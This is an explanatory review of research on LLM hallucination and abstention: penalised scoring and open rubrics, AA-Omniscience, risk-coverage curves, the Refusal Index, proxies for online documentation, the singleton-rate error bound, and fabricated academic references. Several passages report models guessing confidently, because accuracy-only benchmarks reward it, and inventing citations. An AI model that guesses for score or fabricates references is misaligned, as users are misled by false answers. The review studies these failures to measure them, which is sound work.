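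The researchers propose changing the scoring to use "open rubrics", which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. Without the fix, GPT-5's penalised score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated a penalty of 1. This suggests that models can adjust to the stakes to some extent. But they didn't adjust enough at stated penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero without the fix and would each have done better by abstaining on every question.

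With open rubrics, the fix improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the fix, because the researchers changed it for that case. Abstaining can't help when there is no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

The experiment did not involve retraining a model under the new scoring, so the claim that developers would end up with more honest models remains a prediction. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, and that a model that abstains well when told the penalty may not do so when asked an ordinary question. They make a strong case that accuracy is a bad way to choose between models that differ in how often they abstain, but a weaker case that accuracy scores are the main reason models still guess.

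### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers in its main score. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these for their economic importance rather than for how well they are documented online, so the test can't by itself show the effect of documentation.

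An automated agent built on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards some of them. For example, it added a court and a year to a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, because several cases fit the original wording. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

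The researchers also tried the questions on models from many leading developers and used the results to make sure that the final set was hard enough. The set therefore leans towards questions that good models get wrong, and an accuracy of 39% doesn't mean that a model knows 39% of what professionals in these fields would ask. If the filtering was harsher in one domain than another, it could also create a gap in accuracy that doesn't reflect what models generally know about those domains. The researchers concede that, since GPT-5 wrote the questions, the wording may suit OpenAI's models.

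Models answer the questions closed-book, with instructions to admit ignorance rather than answer wrongly. The instructions don't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can't calculate that answering improves its expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. Each model takes the test once, but ten repeated runs with a sample of models gave very similar scores.

At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index. The table shows four of the models. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, ignoring partly correct answers in the error rate.

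| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate among attempted answers | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 56% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 50% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 46% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 58% | about −6 |

("High" is the amount of reasoning GPT-5 did before answering. The launch announcement from Jackson and colleagues gives Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another; the paper has 26%.)

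Haiku's hallucination rate is about a third of GPT-5's because Haiku answered far fewer questions, not because its answers were right more often. When either model did answer, it was wrong more than half the time, so Haiku's 26% hallucination rate is not the chance that one of its answers is false. Abstaining is still useful, because a user who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, and a model with a search tool can search.

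Awkwardly, a model that abstained on every question would score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth out of 36. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of zero, while one that never answered would still score zero.

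Artificial Analysis calls the index the "Net Score" in the current version, v1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original set. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The best score at launch was 4.8. The change of questions can't explain the rise, since it pushed scores down, but it does mean that the exact size of the improvement is unknown.

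The leading models reach their scores in very different ways. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to only about 5% of the questions, less than a quarter of Fable's share. Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three by net score, despite its hallucination rate of 4%. Its accuracy can therefore be no higher than about 48%, and it must leave about half the questions or more without a full answer.

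Results by domain show that a model can be relatively strong in one field and weak in another. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in the science domain but sixteenth overall. The rankings don't show whether models in general are more reliable about law than about health, because Artificial Analysis rescales the scores within each domain. The 600 questions it has made public can't be used to find out either, as the researchers warn that this sample is too small for results by domain.

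### Measuring selective abstention

None of the rates so far shows whether a model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model would get half of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, but abstains on 500 chosen at random. It would give about 250 right answers and 250 wrong ones, for a hallucination rate of 33%. That rate would have looked good at the launch of AA-Omniscience, even though the model was no more likely to abstain on questions it would get wrong than on those it would get right.

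A risk-coverage curve is one way to detect this. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The tester gets an answer and a confidence score for every question, sorts the questions from most to least confident, and calculates the risk at each confidence cut-off. In this made-up example, the model again gets half of 1,000 questions right overall.

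| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 10 | 5% | 18 |
| 40% | 340 | 60 | 15% | 28 |
| 60% | 440 | 160 | 27% | 28 |
| 80% | 480 | 320 | 40% | 16 |
| 100% | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0 |

If the confidence scores were useless, the risk would be about 50% at every level of coverage. Here it falls to 5% when the model answers only the questions it is surest about. Unlike a single abstention rate, the curve shows what a user would gain from a more cautious setting. It also shows how much of a poor score comes from a badly chosen cut-off, since the same model scores 28 or 0 on the index depending on the cut-off.

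The main weakness of the risk-coverage curve is that it needs a confidence score. Testers can ask the model for a percentage, ask the same question many times, or train a second program to predict errors. These methods can disagree, and none necessarily matches how the model decides to abstain in ordinary use. The curve also mixes a model's accuracy with its ability to recognize its own errors, since a model that gets more questions right tends to have a lower risk at any level of coverage.

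Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, proposed the Refusal Index to deal with both problems. The index measures how far a model is more likely to abstain on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. It is calculated as Spearman's rank correlation between the two probabilities across questions. A value of 1 means that both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 means that abstentions are unrelated to errors.

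A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so the researchers estimate the correlation from two rounds of questions. In the first round, the model may abstain. In the second, they prompt it to answer the questions it abstained on. They can then sort all the questions into four groups, according to whether the model abstained at first and whether its answer, free or forced, was wrong.

To get from these counts to a correlation, the researchers assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to abstain and one for the tendency to err. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model abstains when the first score is above some cut-off and errs when the second is above another. A computer finds the value of ρ that best fits the four counts and converts it to a rank correlation with this formula:

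Refusal Index = (6 ÷ π) × arcsin(ρ ÷ 2)

Suppose a model abstains on 500 of 1,000 questions. It gets 100 of the 500 questions it answers freely wrong, and 400 of the other 500 wrong when forced to answer. These counts give a ρ of about 0.81 and a Refusal Index of about 0.80. If it got 200 wrong freely and 300 wrong when forced, the index would be about 0.30. The index would be zero for a model that abstains by coin toss.

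The Refusal Index is useful because it changes little when a prompt makes a model more or less cautious. Pan and colleagues tested five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of abstention. On average, the standard deviation across prompts was 39% of the mean for the abstention rate, 22% for the F-score and only 9% for the Refusal Index. Telling a model to be careful seems to change how often it abstains much more than which questions it abstains on. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose index varied by 23%.

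The index also agreed well with a check that takes more computation, in which the researchers asked each question 100 times and counted the abstentions. Across the 16 models they tested, the index was only weakly related to accuracy. Claude models had the highest values, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse than their accuracy would predict. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open models averaged 0.48, which is well above random abstention but well short of perfect.

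The Refusal Index's rankings of models are less stable than its values for a single model. The researchers measured how well rankings agreed across eight test settings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings score 0.25. The index scored 0.47 and plain accuracy scored 0.87. Once the researchers remove the effects of accuracy and abstention rate, the index does better than the other measures. But 0.49 is still only moderate agreement, so a small difference between two models on one test means little.

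The method also depends on the forced answers. A model made to answer may guess carelessly or get lucky, and the tester cannot tell what it would have said if it had chosen to answer. The assumption of normal distributions may also fail, although the researchers report that it fitted their data.

A high Refusal Index doesn't mean a model abstains often enough. Suppose a model would get half of 1,000 questions wrong but abstains on only ten, all of which it would have got wrong. Those ten abstentions would put its Refusal Index close to 1, but it would still have given 490 wrong answers.

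## Measuring how well a subject is documented online

It is obvious that a national museum is better documented than a village choir, but a tester who compares thousands of subjects needs a number for each. Nobody can count all the text about a subject, so testers use proxies, such as the number of people who read its Wikipedia article. Different proxies can rank the same subjects very differently, partly because "documented online" can mean at least five things:

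- Text about the subject exists in digital form.
- Anyone can reach that text without a password or subscription.
- The text entered the model's training data.
- The training data repeats it many times.
- The text states the particular fact that the question asks about.

A subject can be well documented in one of these senses and badly documented in another.

| Subject | Text exists | Public | In training data | Repeated there | States the fact |
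|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A town covered by a paywalled newspaper archive | Yes | No | Perhaps, under licence | Rarely | Often |
| A minor character on a large fan wiki with few readers | Yes | Yes | Probably | Rarely | Often |
| A famous person's obscure sibling | A little | Yes | Probably | Rarely | Rarely |
| An event after the model's training data ends | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not in training data |
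| A cartoonist known mainly in Turkey | Yes, in Turkish | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, in Turkish | Perhaps, in Turkish |

The pages that the public can read may differ from those in a model's training data. A developer that licenses the archive can train on pages that the public can't read, but one that collects only open web pages will miss them.

The sibling example comes from *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), which found that one model, OLMo2-13B, recognised that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. Both statements express the same fact, so the documentation of that fact is the same for both. But a tester who measures the documentation of the subject would put the question about Diego in the famous group and the question about Raul in the obscure group.

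### Page views, database entries and search results

To get a page-view score, a tester matches a subject to its Wikipedia article and adds up the article's views over a fixed period. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) stopped counting in December 2024, when the training data of the models they studied ended, so that later popularity, such as Greenland's, would not distort the score.

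Page views measure readers' interest rather than how much has been written about a subject. A scandal can bring an actor millions of extra views before anyone has written much about it, while an article on a well-studied mineral may have few readers. A choir with no article gets no views, even if many parish pages describe it.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, used page views to test whether models prefer famous wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. They were comparing 22 models from different developers, so they wanted a measure that didn't depend on any one model's training data. They divided each option's score by the highest score in the same question, and gave a zero to options without an article. This works for comparing options within a question but would be misleading across questions, because an option can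 score 1 just by being the most viewed of four obscure names.

Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, stores facts as short statements, such as a choir's founding year. A tester can count the statements in a subject's entry. *TailNLG* (2026) uses this count to separate well-known subjects such as London from obscure ones such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel. It also limits the obscure group to subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one of English, Italian and Spanish. Errors typically arise because the count partly reflects how the database grew. A bulk import can give a minor asteroid many statements, while a local politician with a long biography elsewhere has only a few. The count also doesn't capture repetition, because a fact needs only one statement however many pages mention it.

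For scientific subjects, a tester can search an index of academic papers and count those that mention the subject in the title or abstract. This count would be high for an enzyme that thousands of papers discuss, even if few members of the public look it up. It is a poor measure for subjects that academics rarely study, and many of the papers counted are behind paywalls.

Search-engine hit counts seem closer to what people ordinarily mean by "documented online". The tester searches for a name in quotation marks and records the number of results the engine reports. But that number is a rough estimate and can include copied pages and pages about other people with the same name. It also reflects the web at the time of the search rather than when the developer collected the training data.

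*KGHaluBench* (2026) combines six statistics into one score, including page views, the length of the subject's page and the number of statements about it. This makes the score less sensitive to a gap in any one source, but a subject with many readers and little text could score the same as one with few readers and a lot of text.

### Counting names in training text

When a model's training text is public, a tester can search it directly. Dolma, a text collection that the research institute Ai2 released with its OLMo models, is the usual example. Version 1.7 has about 2.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so reading through all of it for every name is slow. He et al. needed 20 hours to look up 100 names this way, even with 64 processors.

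Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that avoids this by sorting the text in advance. Take the text "the choir sang and the choir left". The engine considers the text starting from each word to the end, and puts these seven passages in alphabetical order:

1. and the choir left
2. choir left
3. choir sang and the choir left
4. left
5. sang and the choir left
6. the choir left
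7. the choir sang and the choir left

Every passage that begins with "the choir" is now in one block, at places 6 and 7. The engine finds the block's first and last places and calculates a count of two. It stores only the position where each passage starts, in a list called a suffix array, because storing the passages themselves would take far too much space. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase is.

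An exact count of a phrase can still miscount mentions of the subject. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the animal and the American football team, while a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the team "the Bills". Testers therefore often add up the counts for a subject's aliases, but this can introduce new errors. Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. A study by He and colleagues included only names written in unaccented characters, so it would have missed "Doğan Güzel" unless the database also listed an unaccented spelling.

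To measure more closely how well a particular fact is documented, a tester can count the places where the subject and the answer occur together, such as the choir's name and "1987", though some matches might be about a concert that year. According to *API Endpoint*, the guide to infini-gram's public service, the two terms must by default be within 100 tokens of each other. If either term has more than 50,000 matches, the service estimates the count from a sample of documents, and it can return zero even for a common pair such as "birds" and "oil". A zero is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) handles a related problem by recording "no usable count" separately from a successful search with no matches.

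Other tools count two names as occurring together if they are anywhere in the same document. This overstates how often the names appear together in training, because developers cut long documents into pieces and the names may fall in different pieces. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the document counts for an OLMo model were only about 6% too high.

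Counts also depend on which collection of text is searched. The phrase "University of Washington" appears about 2.3 million times in RedPajama. *API Endpoint*, the guide to a related tool called infini-gram mini, lists about 3.2 million for another collection, DCLM, and 0.9 million for a set of web pages from 2025. A tester can therefore compare two subjects only by using counts from the same collection.

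*Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an essay by one of infini-gram's creators, describes open collections as a proxy for training data that is kept secret. He and colleagues provide some evidence that this substitution works. Using Dolma counts, they found that OLMo models recognise a fact more easily when the famous name comes first, as with the Maradonas. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, though nobody outside their developers knows how much of Dolma they trained on. This suggests that Dolma can separate very common names from rare ones for other models too, but not that its exact counts apply to them.

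### Counting mentions under any name

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tried to count every mention of a subject, whatever words the writer used. They labelled the whole of English Wikipedia, then trained 12 small models on it, so they know which subjects each model read about and when. The labels come from three sources:

- Hyperlinks. If an editor linked "Buffalo Bills" to the team's article, the label is almost certainly right. But editors usually link only the first mention in an article.
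- Entity linking. A program reads the words around a name and picks the best match from a list of candidates. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, it recognises that "Buffalo, New York" is the city.
- Coreference resolution. Another program groups expressions that refer to the same thing, so that "the team" and "their" also count as mentions of the Buffalo Bills.

Gottesman and colleagues tested their labels on 1,000 subjects. They retrieved passages about each subject with the labels and with ordinary text searches, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether a sample of the passages really mentioned the subject. The labels yielded more correct passages than the text searches for 66–80% of subjects. When the researchers retrieved many passages per subject, over 97% of those found with the labels were correct, compared with 84% for a case-sensitive search for the main name and 27%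 for a case-insensitive search that included aliases. The researchers used the case-sensitive search as a stand-in for infini-gram, which they didn't run.

The test provides little evidence about pronouns. Leaving out coreference resolution hardly changed the results, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of judging a passage that contains only "his" or "the team". It is also unclear whether a pronoun should count as much as a name. Among facts that appeared at least ten times, those the model got right had a slightly larger share of passages with explicit names.

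The method would be hard to use on a full training collection. Running entity linking and coreference resolution on 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. Dolma is about 700 times larger, so the same equipment would need roughly ten years. Most web pages also lack Wikipedia's carefully chosen links, which were the most useful of the three sources.

Entity linking can also miss every mention of an obscure name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different linking program on public training data and left out every subject with a count of zero, because a zero could mean that the program failed or that the data didn't cover the subject. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of frequency, but in a study of documentation it would remove some of the subjects the tester most wants to know about.

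### How well the proxies agree

The usual measure of agreement is again Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means that two proxies put subjects in the same order. Mozafari and colleagues compared Wikipedia page views with exposure, the number of times a subject's names appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared three proxies with each other: page views, mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and the number of facts in a large database that have the subject as their answer.

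| Proxies compared | Subjects | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and exposure | 2,000, from both extremes | 0.76 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Page views and exposure | The 1,000 with least exposure | 0.10 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Page views and exposure | The 1,000 with most exposure | 0.41 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Page views and Wikipedia mentions | 35,868 | 0.35 | *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors* |
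| Number of facts and Wikipedia mentions | 35,868 | 0.31 | *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors* |
| Number of facts and page views | 35,868 | 0.24 | *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors* |

The 0.76 correlation depends heavily on how Mozafari and colleagues chose the subjects. From 5,000 subjects of each of five types, such as people and places, they kept only the 200 with the least exposure and the 200 with the most, leaving out the 92% in between. A proxy that put every subject in the correct group but ordered each group at random would score 0.75, because three-quarters of the variation in rank is between the groups. The result therefore shows little more than that page views can separate the very obscure from the very famous. For the least exposed people and places, the correlation was practically zero.

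The lower figures from *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors* come from a sample of articles so small that the sports network ESPN appeared in it only once, and such low counts are unreliable. The researchers also left out subjects that scored zero on any of the three proxies. The comparison uses only Wikipedia and Wikidata, and He and colleagues warn that sources such as Wikidata give only a partial view of a model's training text.

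Abdallah and colleagues checked page views against how predictable each name was to the models. They gave each model the name alone, without a question, and calculated the average log-probability of its tokens, which is higher for more predictable names. The correlation with page views ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across the 22 models. The paper reports a mean of 0.70, though the values in its table average 0.67.

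This is good evidence that page views are related to how familiar a name is to a model. It is weaker evidence about documentation, because a model may give a high probability to a name like "St Mary's Church Choir", which consists of common words in a common order, without training on any text about that choir. Model size also matters, since the lowest and highest correlations both came from the Qwen2.5 family, at 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters respectively, and models in one family probably train on similar text.

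Another option is to ask a model which of two subjects is more popular and build a ranking from many such comparisons. Mozafari and colleagues did this with the larger OLMo model. Its rankings had a correlation with exposure of 0.80 overall and 0.31 for the least exposed subjects, better than page views in both cases. They conclude that models' popularity rankings follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. But they report no correlation between the model's rankings and page views, so their results don't test that claim directly.

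Using a model's own familiarity with a subject to measure documentation would also make refusal-rate analysis partly circular. If a model abstains more on names that are less familiar to it, that shows a link between familiarity and abstention, but not that thin documentation caused either.

### Many facts or many repetitions

Comparing whole domains adds another problem. The total number of times a domain's facts appear in the training text can be large because thousands of pages repeat a few facts or because the domain has many facts that hardly any page repeats. The figures below are made up.

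| Domain | Facts | Average appearances per fact | Total appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 200 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Village histories | 2 million | 2 | 4 million |
| A television series | 100,000 | 20 | 2 million |

Village histories have twice as much total documentation as the television series. But the fact needed to answer a typical question appears only twice for a village, compared with 20 times for the series. If repetition helps a model learn a fact, the model should do better on the series. A tester who ranked the domains by total documentation would then see accuracy rise as the total fell, and might wrongly conclude that documentation doesn't matter. Ranking by the number of facts would be even worse, because it would put capital cities last.

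Averages can also mislead, because a few subjects account for most mentions. He and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the English-named subjects they looked up appear fewer than 1,000 times in Dolma, while about 5% appear more than 100,000 times. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found a similar imbalance among 215 countries and territories in the training text of an OLMo 2 model, where a small group, including the United States and France, appeared far more often than the rest.

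Suppose a domain has 100 subjects, of which five have 200,000 mentions each and 95 have 500 each. The average is 10,475 mentions, about 20 times the figure for a typical subject. The median, 500, describes most of the domain much better. Neither figure applies to a test that asks only about the five famous subjects, so it is most useful to count mentions of the facts the questions ask about. The number of facts in the domain is worth reporting separately, as a measure of how much there is to know.

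## How answers change as documentation gets thinner

Several studies have found that models answer fewer questions correctly as documentation gets thinner. It is less clear whether they give wrong answers instead, abstain, or do a mixture of both that depends on the model and on how the tester asks. Theory predicts wrong answers fairly precisely for one kind of model, but it predicts almost nothing about abstentions.

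### Facts that appear only once

The best-known prediction uses the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. Take a tiny collection of text with ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two obituaries each give the birthday of a person whom no other page mentions. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. (The denominator is the number of statements. Counting people instead would give 50%, since two of the four appear only once.)

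The Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, links this rate to facts missing from the text. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, 20 of them from species she caught only once, the estimate puts the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species at 20%. Catching many species only once suggests that there are many others she hasn't caught. By the same reasoning, about one in five further birthday statements would be about someone not yet mentioned, though ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate.

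Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to derive a lower bound on the error rate of a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to answer users. Roughly, the error rate can't be lower than the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala gave an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but it left out prompts and abstentions, which the newer version includes.

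The argument has four steps:

1. Any language model can double as a judge of whether statements are true. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability and rejects it otherwise.
2. If the training data never gives a person's birthday, the true date might as well come out of a hat after training has finished. Faced with an even mix of true and false statements about such birthdays, the judge does no better than a coin toss.
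3. A model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's. The judge is wrong half the time on unseen birthdays, so the model's error rate is at least about the share of questions whose answers it never saw.
4. Nobody can observe that share directly, but the singleton rate estimates it.

The errors therefore fall on people the model never read about. The bound would hold even if the model had memorised both birthdays from the obituaries.

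The full version in Kalai and colleagues has some correction terms:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ w − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of poor calibration, explained below. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. The third term matters unless *N* is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the floor is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million. For 10,000 examples, the floor is below zero and therefore useless.

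The lower bound on the error rate is also about as high as it could be. The supplement from Kalai and colleagues describes a simple program that memorises every answer in the training data, abstains as often as the data does, and guesses the rest at random. With a singleton rate of 20%, this program would be wrong about 20% of the time.

If nearly every museum's founding year appears on many pages, the singleton rate is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate. Capital cities are like this, and models rarely get them wrong. If 60% of the statements about when choirs were founded appear only once, a pretrained model should get roughly 60% or more of choirs' founding years wrong. This assumes that testers ask about each choir in proportion to how often it appears in the training data. A tester who instead takes choirs from a national register and asks about each one once will include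 more that the data never mentions, so the error rate should be higher.

### Why the bound allows abstention

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The answers follow no pattern. This is nearly true of birthdays but less so of founding years, because a model might guess the right decade from a choir's name or town.
- The training data contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. Without these assumptions, Kalai and colleagues would expect more errors.
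- The training examples are questions and answers of the same kind as the test. The researchers admit that this is unrealistic, and again expect more errors when it fails.
- The model is calibrated, so δ is small. In other words, the share of the model's own output to which it gives a high probability matches the share of training text to which it does.

Calibration is the assumption that matters for refusal rates. "I don't know" is a valid reply under the theorem, so a model that always gave that reply would never make an error. The bound still holds because such a model would be badly calibrated. It would abstain far more often than abstentions appear in its training text, so its δ would be large enough to cancel the singleton rate.

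Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if there were a mismatch, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. This is also why adding some abstentions to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. A calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as the text does, and would still make up answers to the other questions it couldn't answer.

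Later training may not preserve calibration. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI describes hallucinations as inevitable only for "base models" (pretrained models). For other systems, it gives the counterexample of a hypothetical program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint also reprints charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of later training that rewards good replies, and less so afterwards.

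Chatbot users nearly always use models that have had this later training. For those models, the bound is best read as a claim about what pretraining leaves for developers to fix. It gives a reason to expect more gaps in a model's knowledge of choirs than of museums, but it can't predict how often a finished model will admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025) largely support the link between errors, the singleton rate and calibration.

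### The long tail

Researchers measured the effect of thin documentation well before the current generation of models. They often call obscure subjects the "long tail", after the shape of a chart that ranks subjects by how often they appear in text.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) builds on three of these studies. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mention the relevant subject. Mallen and colleagues (2023) introduced the PopQA test and found that models' memory was reliable only for popular subjects, while obscure ones required a search. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Head-to-Tail*, also found that accuracy fell from popular to obscure subjects across a range of models.

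Smith and colleagues studied how far a larger model can make up for thinner documentation, which a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show.

### Ten references on school dropout

Smith and colleagues tested models on academic references, an awkward case for the singleton bound. Academics publicise their work, so a paper's details tend to appear on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues would therefore expect a low singleton rate, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

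In the experiment, researchers asked each of 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics came in six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. The education group, for example, contained "education", "girls education", "school dropout" and "school dropout prevention in rural areas". The researchers estimated how well documented each topic was by counting the works in OpenAlex, an index of academic literature, that mention it in the title or abstract. The counts ranged from 8.6 million for "energy" to 32 for rural school dropout.

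A tool called SourceVerify looked for each reference in several databases and compared the details. A matching title, author list, year, journal or identifier raised the score, and conflicting details lowered it. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier scores 0.60 out of 1. The researchers multiplied this score by a relevance score of 1, 0.5 or 0, so the same reference would end up with 0.30 if the paper were only partly on the topic. They called the result "quality". An average quality of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the references were real.

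The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. Quality rose with the amount of literature for 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. The exception was Grok 3, at −0.04.

Small models' references often looked more like filled-in templates than memorized citations. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

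Larger models made fewer errors and could also recall papers that were more obscure. The median reference that SourceVerify confirmed had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This fits the idea that a model needs to see a paper's details many times to recall them, and that a larger model needs fewer repetitions.

### Size against documentation

The researchers fitted an equation to 16 models from four families:

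quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve (or sigmoid) that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constants make sense only if *P* is in billions.

For a model with 405 billion parameters, the first term is 1.48 × 2.61, or 3.86. On climate change, with 1.2 million works, the second term is 0.46 × 6.09, or 2.80. The total is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, which gives a quality of 0.81. On rural school dropout, with 32 works, the second term is 0.69, so the total falls to −0.64 and the quality to 0.35. The table gives the equation's predictions for some other combinations.

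| Parameters | 32 works | 10,000 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Making a model ten times larger raises the predicted quality as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600. But the amount of literature varies so widely between topics that it still makes a large difference at every model size.

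The equation comes from an idea about how neural networks store information. A network has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions to put them in, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another when recalled. A larger network has less interference, and a concept that appears more often in training has a stronger signal. Smith and colleagues say that this idea motivated the equation but that the data don't prove the idea. A straight line fitted nearly as well, explaining 57% of the variation compared with 60% for the sigmoid.

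That 60% applies to the 16 models in the fit and their 3,661 references, not to all 38 models. All 16 are "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word. Size accounts for about 42 percentage points and topic frequency for about 18. The remaining 40% must come from things the equation leaves out, such as differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are the same size and were tested on the same topics, but Llama averaged 0.32 and Qwen 0.05.

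The paper's abstract says that the two variables explain 74–94% within individual families. These figures appear to come from fits of quality against size alone, with three to six models each. Fits with so few points usually look good, so this isn't strong evidence that the equation works better within a family.

Smith and colleagues also used the equation to estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout. But their published constants give about 33 trillion, and no more than 35 trillion after allowing for rounding. Even 33 trillion is about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and is the largest model they tested whose size is public.

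Neither figure is very reliable, because the largest model in the fit has only 405 billion parameters. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the equation predicts 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on rural school dropout. The model scored 0.90 and 0.43, so the prediction was too high for the obscure topic. One reason may be that, unlike a dense model, DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only some of its parameters for each word.

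### Problems with the reference test

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that counting the works on a topic mixes the number of facts with how often each appears. Totals for whole domains have the same problem. A model that remembered the same small share of the literature on climate change and on rural school dropout would find ten real references far more easily for climate change. A question about a choir's founding year has one right answer however obscure the choir is, so the slope for such questions could be quite different.

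To check the scoring, four reviewers gave 301 ratings of 288 references, and SourceVerify agreed with 94.4% of the ratings on whether the reference was real. It never accepted a fake reference. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper that the model had cited with at least one wrong detail. If these errors are more common with obscure papers, which seems likely, the true effect of documentation is a little weaker than the reported one.

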